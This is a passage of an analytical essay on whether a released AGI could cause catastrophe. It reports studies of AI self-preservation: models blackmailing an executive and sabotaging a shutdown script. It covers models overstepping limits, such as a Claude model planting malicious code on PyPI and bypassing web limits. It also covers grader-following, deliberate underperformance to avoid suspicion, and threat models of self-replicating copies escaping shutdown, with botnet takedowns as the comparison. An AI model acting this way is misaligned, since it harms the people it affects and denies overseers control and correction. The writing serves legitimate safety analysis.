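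In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent would probably do if its desires were random. He finds that such an agent tends to be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and making choices that give it more choices later. But he finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, because random desires are as likely to count against an outcome as in favour of it. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

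Gallow's objection works against a claim about goals in general, but it is weaker against the goals AI systems actually get, which are far from random. Companies want software that finishes long jobs, and a system cannot finish a job if somebody turns it off halfway. The bias Gallow describes towards having later choices also favours staying on to some extent, since a system that is off makes no choices.

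A system has a reason to keep running and gather resources if its goal takes a long time or never ends and it has few preferences about how to achieve it. That reason may be weak. A model asked to fix a bug within a few hours gains nothing from committing fraud to get resources, and a model trained to be obedient may accept being shut down even when continuing to run would help it reach its goal. The argument therefore gets stronger as people give models longer tasks, so it matters how long a task models can complete.

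### How long a job models can do

METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. This length is a measure of difficulty based on how long people take, and the model itself may work much faster or slower.

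The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At the faster rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, in another nine or ten months.

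The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR (2026) said in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of growth, an error that large would shift the projected date for month-long tasks by only about four months.

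But equal multiples of task length do not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so part of the earlier growth required little progress. For longer tasks, Fithian's curve is close to a straight line, so equal multiples there do mean roughly equal progress.

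Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

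For an escaped system, the kind of task probably matters more than its length. Models do best when they can check their work and try again, and worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline at designing them, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. A system hiding from investigators cannot test whether they will find it, and it may not learn that it has made a mistake until somebody deletes it. If it had to complete ten tasks in a row with a 50% chance of success on each, and any failure exposed it, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. METR's 2026 assessment of four AI developers, which 80,000 Hours describes, found that models could start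 small unauthorised operations inside these companies but lacked the judgement to keep them hidden for long.

### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

The best-known evidence on whether models tend to act unprompted comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of "agentic misalignment". The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a simulated company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The Jerusalem Post notes that misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

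Either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement was enough to lead models to take harmful actions. In one version, the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and models leaked confidential documents to a competitor even though nobody had threatened to replace them. In another, models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, even though the replacement would have pursued the same goal. Instrumental convergence alone can't easily explain the blackmail, since replacement didn't threaten the goal. It looks more as if the models valued their own continuation, or were acting out a character who did.

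Critics thought the scenario was contrived because it put the compromising emails in front of the model and left it few options besides blackmail and failure. Anthropic accepted this and said it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have suspected a test, but that does not obviously explain the results. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and only 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

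Palisade ran a simpler experiment the same year. A model worked through a few easy maths problems on a computer until a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first even if it left problems unsolved, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then ran more tests. Some models still interfered despite clearer instructions, and they did so more often when warned that they would never run again.

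Ambiguity is probably the better explanation for most of o3's sabotage. Even so, the model removed an obstacle to an unfinished task, which is roughly what Omohundro predicted the chess robot would do. The effect of the "never run again" warning is harder to explain by ambiguity, because the warning doesn't affect which instruction takes priority.

Claude may have resorted to blackmail by imitating text it was trained on. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. If Anthropic is right, developers can train away this kind of self-preservation, which would be hard if it followed simply from having goals. But a careless developer would train on much the same internet text and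 might skip the correction.

### Overreach on real networks

Claude models have attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody planned these incidents, so they are better evidence of what models do unprompted than those experiments, in which researchers wrote the dilemmas. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of the incidents and disclosed a fourth. In each case, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

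Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run. It decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, so that its fictional target would install it. Registering with PyPI required an email address, and the model sought a phone number to get one. To buy the number, it tried credentials for payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Nobody had asked it to obtain money or set up a false account. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, because the model tried to acquire money as a means of completing a harmless exercise.

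Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence, out of context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the network was real. In 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, it said the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

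Reminding the model to stay within the exercise became less effective as it took more turns. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came between the reminder and its next action. A computer worm does not respond to reminders at all. Still, an AI system that works unattended for a day may be thousands of turns past its last instruction from a person.

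Other models overreached in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model stopped when it realised the systems were real, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the situation was a simulation.

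Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic also compared two versions of it. The company had trained only one on tasks that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now calls a mistake. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, and a developer with none would have even less reason to choose the version that gives up.

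Similar behaviour appeared in other tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs at UK AISI, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much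 less severe than the earlier attacks, but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Working for the grader

Training may explain some of this overreach. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model.

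Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then gave copies of each version opposite false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that it couldn't finish without the tool. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

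| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader and ignored its developers' wishes, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The researchers found the same trend with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

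Training that rewards cheating makes the tendency much stronger. A version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference on one stylistic choice, while the ordinary version shifted 33. In Anthropic's simulations, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with similar training broke into an outside company in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight production models did.

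These results suggest that a developer who trains a model heavily for ability but skips safety training will tend to get one that follows the scoring system more than its developer's instructions. They do not show that released models seek reward to the same degree, because developers give those models safety training that the o3 versions lacked.

### An assigned task or a lasting aim

A system overreaches when it breaks rules or harms people to complete a task it was given. It has a lasting aim of its own if it pursues the same goal across unrelated tasks, keeps pursuing it after a task ends, and will sacrifice the task for it. An overreaching system does damage while pursuing a known goal, and people can often stop it by cancelling the task or correcting a misunderstanding. A system with a lasting aim would treat either step as an obstacle to that aim.

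Nearly all the evidence up to December 2026 shows overreach. Mythos 5 was still trying to solve its exercise when the session timed out. In the September cases, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between copies or attempts to evade oversight. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

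Some results are harder to classify. The models that used blackmail when nothing threatened their goal seem to have been driven by something besides that goal. In a follow-up to that study, Anthropic describes agents altering records and hiding a code change, and lists protecting another model as one motive a model may act on against its user's instructions.

Reward-seeking comes closer to a lasting aim because it carries over from one task to the next. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to their goals. Their method cannot be used to determine which kind a given model is. A model of the first kind has no clear reason to escape, because there is no grader outside to please, though it might try to seize control of the scoring. A model of the second kind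 would stop pleasing graders once they had no power over it.

That possibility also limits the reassurance a clean record can offer. A system that hid its aim and waited would pass the same tests as a harmless one, and models already show some awareness of who is watching. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic's researchers told it that no operator would read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers to a task but deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. But it did this to get through the task, and current models make enough clumsy mistakes that a long-running secret plan would probably have been noticed.

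People can also give a model a lasting goal by assigning it a task with no end, such as increasing a shop's profits. A model that overreaches on a one-day exercise stops when the day is over, but a model with the same habits and an endless task would have a continuing reason to find money, avoid shutdown and keep spare copies of itself.

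## Replication without a plan and planning without easy replication: the comparison with engineered pathogens

Pathogens are the hardest counterexample to the claim that self-replication sets AGI apart. Once released, a contagious pathogen copies itself, needs no owner to pay for its upkeep, and can't be recalled. Defenders of the claim contrast an AGI with a pathogen in a freezer, which is slightly unfair because it compares a running AI with a stored microbe, and AI weights on a disk also do nothing until someone runs them.

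### Two escapes, 1977 and 1978

In May 1977, laboratories in three parts of northern China isolated an H1N1 flu virus that soon spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which had died out in people by 1957. A virus that had spread unnoticed for 27 years would have mutated far more, so this one had almost certainly been kept in a freezer.

Researchers disagree about how the 1977 virus got out. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compare a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial that went wrong, and deliberate release as a weapon. They favour the vaccine trial. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as viruses weakened for live vaccines typically do. A leading Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, also told a colleague that the virus came from trials that exposed several thousand military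 recruits to live H1N1. A single laboratory leak does not easily explain why nearly identical viruses appeared in three places at about the same time.

Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, call the event an accidental release during laboratory work, though they too suspect an incompletely weakened vaccine strain. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* leaves both possibilities open. Which is right hardly matters for a comparison with AGI. Unless the virus was a weapon, which Rozo and Gronvall think unlikely, people who meant no harm released a replicator by mistake, much as a careless AGI developer would.

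People may even have started the 1977 H1N1 pandemic while preparing for a different one that never came. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) begins its chronology in early 1976, when a small outbreak of swine flu at an American army base led the United States to launch a nationwide vaccination programme. Rozo and Gronvall think the alarm revived H1N1 research in other countries.

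The 1977 flu was mild, killing about 5 people in every 100,000, slightly fewer than ordinary seasonal flu. It mostly infected people in their mid-twenties or younger, who had little or no immunity to the old strain, and it spread very fast among them. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76 per cent, fell ill in nine days. *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors* notes that the virus kept circulating alongside the dominant H3N2 strain, although new flu strains had usually replaced old ones. It lasted until another H1N1 virus displaced it in 2009.

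Smallpox is far deadlier, but when it escaped in Birmingham in 1978 it infected only two people. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) describes how Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above the university's smallpox laboratory, fell ill on 11 August. Doctors took her rash for a drug reaction and did not diagnose smallpox for 13 days. By then she had gone to work, visited a neighbour and moved to her parents' home. She died on 11 September. Her mother, the other person infected, recovered. Investigators never established how the virus had reached Parker.

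Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing, isolating and vaccinating her contacts. They had time because smallpox usually takes 10 to 12 days to cause symptoms, and vaccination within three days of exposure generally works. Flu takes only a day or two to cause symptoms, and in 1977 a whole generation had no protection against it. The speed of spread and the defences already available affected the size of these two accidents more than the deadliness of the virus did.

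Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The 1977 flu is the only one that researchers widely believe spread worldwide, though they still dispute the origin of COVID-19.

Some dangerous pathogens hardly spread between people. In 1979 workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter without replacing it, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. Officially, 66 people died. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so most patients had lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, and the accident's effects were closer to those of a chemical leak than an epidemic.

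### Mirror life

No known laboratory accident has released a pathogen that was both very deadly and impossible to contain, but some biologists fear that mirror bacteria would be both.

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one from existing life because it proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. A laboratory might be able to make one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this is 10 to 30 years away.

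In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They included Kevin Esvelt, who had helped design the self-limiting gene drives, and several researchers who had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. The scientists argue that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely react to a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that normally alert the immune system, and they do not reliably trigger antibody production.

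Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system kills them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. If so, they would not need the adaptations to a host that most pathogens need, and might infect people, animals and plants alike. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in the environment and inside living bodies, and engineers could modify them to eat ordinary glucose.

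A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria dependent on an ingredient not found in nature, a safeguard once proposed for nanomachines as the "vitamin architecture". Adamala and colleagues do not think this would be enough. The bacteria might evolve out of the dependence, someone might make a mistake, and once the bacteria existed, it would be fairly easy to engineer a version without the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could apply them across all the world's ecosystems. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Sebastian Oehm, one of Adamala's co-authors, says mirror life would be in the environment "basically forever".

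All this is uncertain, because nobody can test an organism that does not exist and experiments so far have involved only its molecules. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this and invite other scientists to prove them wrong. But most of them began as sceptics, and several had a professional interest in reaching the opposite conclusion, so their warning is more credible than a similar one from people who had always opposed the work.

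Scientific and international bodies have since mostly agreed with the warning without turning it into law. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. According to United Nations University's summary of their brief, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers consider mirror molecules low-risk but self-replicating mirror life an extraordinarily high risk, and they want a global forum to set red lines. At a panel covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for keeping such lines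 few and narrow.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Yudkowsky says much the same about the "first critical try" with AGI, although a mirror bacterium would have no aims or plans.

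### Copying and planning as separate properties

Replication and strategic agency can occur separately, as the table shows.

| | Does not plan | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies itself slowly or not at all** | Nuclear bomb | Human group |
| **Copies itself quickly** | Contagious pathogen, once released | AGI, if it can get suitable hardware |

A human group, such as an army or a terrorist organisation, can plan well but grows slowly. It has to recruit people, train them for months or years and keep them loyal, and any of them may inform on the others. A copy of an AI model has all the skills of the original as soon as it starts running. The AGI entry is conditional because current systems have shown only parts of what it requires.

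People who oversee biology already treat replication as a basic dividing line. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) proposes first asking whether an artificial cell contains genetic material and whether it replicates. Whether it can evolve or acquire new functions comes later in the list, and none of the questions is about planning, because cells do not plan.

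### People who plan and a pathogen that spreads

A group of people with a contagious pathogen would have both replication and planning without any AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to trying this in the 1990s. It had plenty of money and wanted to kill on a huge scale, which places it in what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

The cult's biological weapons failed. It could not tell which natural strains of the botulism bacterium were useful, and the anthrax it grew was a vaccine strain. In March 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Purer sarin would probably have killed far more.

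Aum lacked knowledge more than money, and an AI adviser might supply that knowledge. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, and calls for several layers of defence before such abilities advance much further. Better advice might also have led Aum to choose a different weapon. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin normally spreads from person to person, so the cult had to expose every victim itself, whereas a contagious disease reaches most of its victims through other infected people.

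Even so, a cult with a virus would not be quite like an AGI, because the cult can plan but can't multiply quickly, and the virus multiplies but no one can redirect it after release. Defenders can deal with the two separately. Japanese police raided Aum's buildings two days after the subway attack and later arrested its leaders, which ended its ability to plan more attacks. If Aum had released a virus, the arrests would not have stopped it from spreading, but a vaccine might have, and no one would have been left to release a second strain that evaded the vaccine. If an AGI had copied itself, every copy that defenders missed could keep planning.

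A misaligned AGI might also use a pathogen. This would take planning, but the AGI might not need to copy itself, because the pathogen replicates. In Yudkowsky's protein example, a single system and one deceived person are enough to start the chain of events. Such a system could not catch the disease, whereas the members of a cult that released a pathogen would have to survive it.

### Evolution among AI copies

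A virus population adapts because its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of offspring. The artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that an AI model that copies its own weights file produces exact copies, so selection has no variation to act on. Segerie expected competition among escaped copies to favour those best at preserving themselves, but that does not follow if the copies are identical.

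Hintze then tested ways inherited differences could arise. In the simplest, a parent model writes out a short program. A computer runs the program, which trains a new model on the program's own text so that the new model can write it out too. The program is used twice, as instructions to run and as text to learn from, much like the description in von Neumann's machine. The model picks each character with some randomness, and the resulting errors act as mutations.

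All of these mutations were fatal in the basic version, because almost any typing error breaks a program. Hintze therefore added comments, which the computer ignores. When an error changed the word "ever" to "evs." in a comment, all 20 offspring of the model that carried it inherited the change.

Selection then improved such replicators. Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier, whose offspring were exact only 5.5 per cent of the time, and gave every member the same amount of computing. After 16 generations, offspring were exact 92 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of two mutations. Another lineage evolved a perfect strategy for a simple game of catching falling blocks in 107 steps, because its program introduced changes into the part that played the game. Information that was not under selection decayed, and in a lineage that carried 100 facts, 26 had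 picked up errors after 300 steps.

Mutating the weights directly worked much worse. Hintze let small models copy their weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out because the changes broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. In 12 populations, a mutation switched off the line of code that made the changes. Selection favoured the models with this mutation because their copies were exact and none were broken, and evolution stopped once these models took over.

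These models had about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, so the experiments prove a principle but are little evidence of how a large model would evolve. Hintze also had a real language model with 600 million parameters train a newly built one on text the original had generated. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Better copies would take longer, and training 100 of them on one high-end gaming card would take about four and a half years.

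A model could also use fewer resources by copying its weights exactly and then training the copy further on texts that the lineage inherits and alters, a method Hintze did not test. Offspring would then inherit what their parents had learned. Something similar already happens without any change to the weights. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models did better when earlier copies had left them notes. Copies with identical weights can also have different instructions and harnesses, and selection could act on any of these if they were passed on. A weaker form of Segerie's worry therefore still applies.

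A capable system might prefer not to evolve. Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the aims that serve most goals, and a system with that aim would have reason to reject any method of copying that let its descendants' goals drift. It would give up a source of adaptation that viruses depend on, and its copies would all have the same weaknesses, so a method that stopped one might stop them all. But it would lose less than a virus would, because it could plan instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

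### Selection and foresight

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies now, even if the result is disastrous later. In an earlier run, Hintze let the fastest copiers become parents without counting how many of their offspring worked. One mutant was very fast because it hardly trained its offspring, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in the seventeenth generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population went extinct one generation later. A system that could predict the results of its choices would have avoided this.

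Foresight also lets a system accept a loss now for a gain later. Selection can give a virus a long silent phase, as it has with HIV, but no virus can delay illness until it has infected enough people. A system that plans could delay its harmful actions in this way if it could tell when it had spread far enough.

The same difference affects how pathogens and AI systems respond to countermeasures. A flu virus gets around a vaccine through mutations that happen to help, usually over months or years. The smallpox virus in Birmingham had no chance to change before officials vaccinated everyone near it. The Toronto worm, by contrast, tried another method when an attack failed. A more capable planner could prepare for a countermeasure before anyone used it, or interfere with the people developing it.

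An opponent's ability to plan gives defenders options they don't have against a virus. They can deceive an opponent that acts on predictions, for instance by leaving it a false opportunity, and they can sometimes deter it or bargain with it.

### Deadliness, hosts and survivors

A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to infect others. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Somewhat milder strains soon took over, because rabbits that lived longer passed the virus to more rabbits. This tendency doesn't always hold. Smallpox stayed deadly for centuries, and a disease that spreads before its victims feel ill can kill them afterwards with little effect on its spread. Mirror bacteria might largely escape the trade-off, since they could persist in soil and water after killing their hosts.

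An AI does not have to damage a computer to run on it, so copying itself and doing harm are separate choices for an AGI. A system that spread without doing anything suspicious might give the computers' owners no reason to look for it. But an AGI that killed most people early would soon lose the hardware it ran on, because people operate the power stations, repair the cables and make the chips. To avoid this, it would have to wait until machines could do that work, and an impatient or badly informed system might not wait.

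For now, a new flu virus is a much better replicator than any AI system. Pathogens can find hosts much more easily, because there are about eight billion people who travel and meet one another every day, while computers that can run a capable model are scarce. Hintze thinks the resources needed to run a current large model would make its covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change that.

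A planner, however, would be better than a pathogen at reaching survivors. As an epidemic spreads, each case meets fewer people who can still catch the disease, and the outbreak usually fades while many people remain uninfected. Others escape by avoiding exposure. American Samoa kept ships out during the 1918 flu pandemic and recorded no deaths from the disease. Unlike a virus, a planner could notice that it had missed an island and work out how to reach it, and might release a second pathogen or cut off the island's food supply.

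An AGI would hunt down scattered survivors only if it saw some benefit in doing so. It would also need the means, including equipment that still worked after most of the people who maintained it had died. Mirror bacteria could reach many survivors without any motive, because they would persist in the environment and expose people repeatedly, but they would not seek out people in sealed shelters.

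Survivors of a pandemic could keep humanity from going extinct, but they matter less to the third premise of the proliferation argument if "catastrophe" means something short of extinction. A pandemic could leave most people alive and still meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

### Which property carries the difference

Self-replication distinguishes AGI from bombs but not from contagious pathogens, which currently replicate better than AI systems do. AGI would differ from pathogens in having strategic agency. Human groups have that too, and AGI would differ from them mainly in how fast it can copy itself. The combination of self-replication and strategic agency therefore sets AGI apart, but only the agency distinguishes it from engineered pathogens. The evidence for agency is also weaker than the evidence for replication, because experimenters have watched AI systems copy themselves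 many times but have not yet clearly seen one pursue a lasting aim of its own.

Critics can answer that a pathogen may not need a strategy to be catastrophic. If Adamala and colleagues are right, a single mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory could do irreversible harm to much of life on Earth. Strategic agency would then be only one way for a single release to be enough. Defenders also can't dismiss the objection from earlier technologies by saying that biology never posed this kind of danger, since dozens of prominent biologists believe that one branch of it would.

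The response to mirror life also differed from a pivotal act. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and that it work with China on shared restraint. This choice is easier than it would be with AGI. Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria that scientists could not get by other means, while companies expect enormous profits from AGI. Building a mirror bacterium first also would not help a country stop other laboratories from making one, whereas an aligned AGI might help its builder stop rival AGI projects.

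## Whether a spreading system could be shut down

People who say that nobody could recall a released AGI may mean that defenders couldn't stop the number of copies from growing, couldn't remove most of them, or couldn't remove every one. Some of these tasks are much harder than others, and safety does not always require the hardest.

If defenders keep removing copies faster than the copies replace themselves, the running population dies out, though perhaps slowly. In the earlier example, where unhindered copies double every three days, defenders who took an average of three days to remove each copy would cut 10,000 copies to about one in three months. If they took four days, the same reduction would take about 16 months.

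How many copies defenders would have to remove depends on what the remaining ones could do. If the copies supported themselves through fraud, stopping their growth would limit the losses, and removing most of them would leave a minor crime problem. But if a handful of copies could design a pathogen, or a single copy could rebuild the population, defenders would have to find every running copy before it acted.

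Protecting the targets of an attack might make a shutdown unnecessary. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a proposal from the American research organisation RAND to stop a superintelligence when it attacks critical infrastructure. Such defences would also work against people who misuse an obedient AI. But they would have to hold against every kind of attack, and nobody has shown that they could.

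### Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls. Defenders have dismantled botnets for many years, and their records show how much of a botnet they usually manage to remove.

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. About 30 per cent of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses, and the worm's author needed to register only one of them to send new instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes how an informal alliance of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses first. When a new version raised the number to 50,000 a day, the alliance had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely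 succeeded. Its members considered this their biggest success, but they also said their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how slowly Conficker infections declined. Six years after defenders had neutralised its botnet, nearly a million machines still had the worm. In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year, and at that rate a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Some countries had set up national centres to warn owners and help them clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it had become harmless, and they would presumably try harder against a dangerous AI. But many owners seem to have been beyond the reach of any clean-up campaign.

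GameOver Zeus, malware that stole bank logins, had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, according to eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*. It usually arrived in spam sent by another botnet. The infected machines passed orders to one another, so there was no single server to seize, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, which helped with the takedown. Police and private companies nevertheless took control of the network on 30 May 2014. By July, the criminals had lost control of all or nearly all of the active machines, but the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*.

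The police went further against Emotet, a botnet that rented out access to its victims' computers. In January 2021 the authorities took over the several hundred servers around the world that it relied on (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that the authorities then replaced the malware on some servers with a file of their own. The roughly 1.6 million infected computers were meant to download this file during a routine update. In April the police triggered a mass uninstall that effectively wiped out the botnet.

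Emotet came back that November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines already infected with TrickBot. By March 2022, Emotet had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022). The police had removed almost every copy, but some of the people who could rebuild the botnet were still free and had allies willing to help.

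In all three cases, defenders did best at cutting infected machines off from the criminals, which left the malware in place but mostly harmless. That method would not work against an AI copy that runs its own model and makes its own decisions, because such a copy does not need outside commands. Cutting the connection would still work against copies that depend on a model running elsewhere, like those on the small devices in the Toronto worm experiment.

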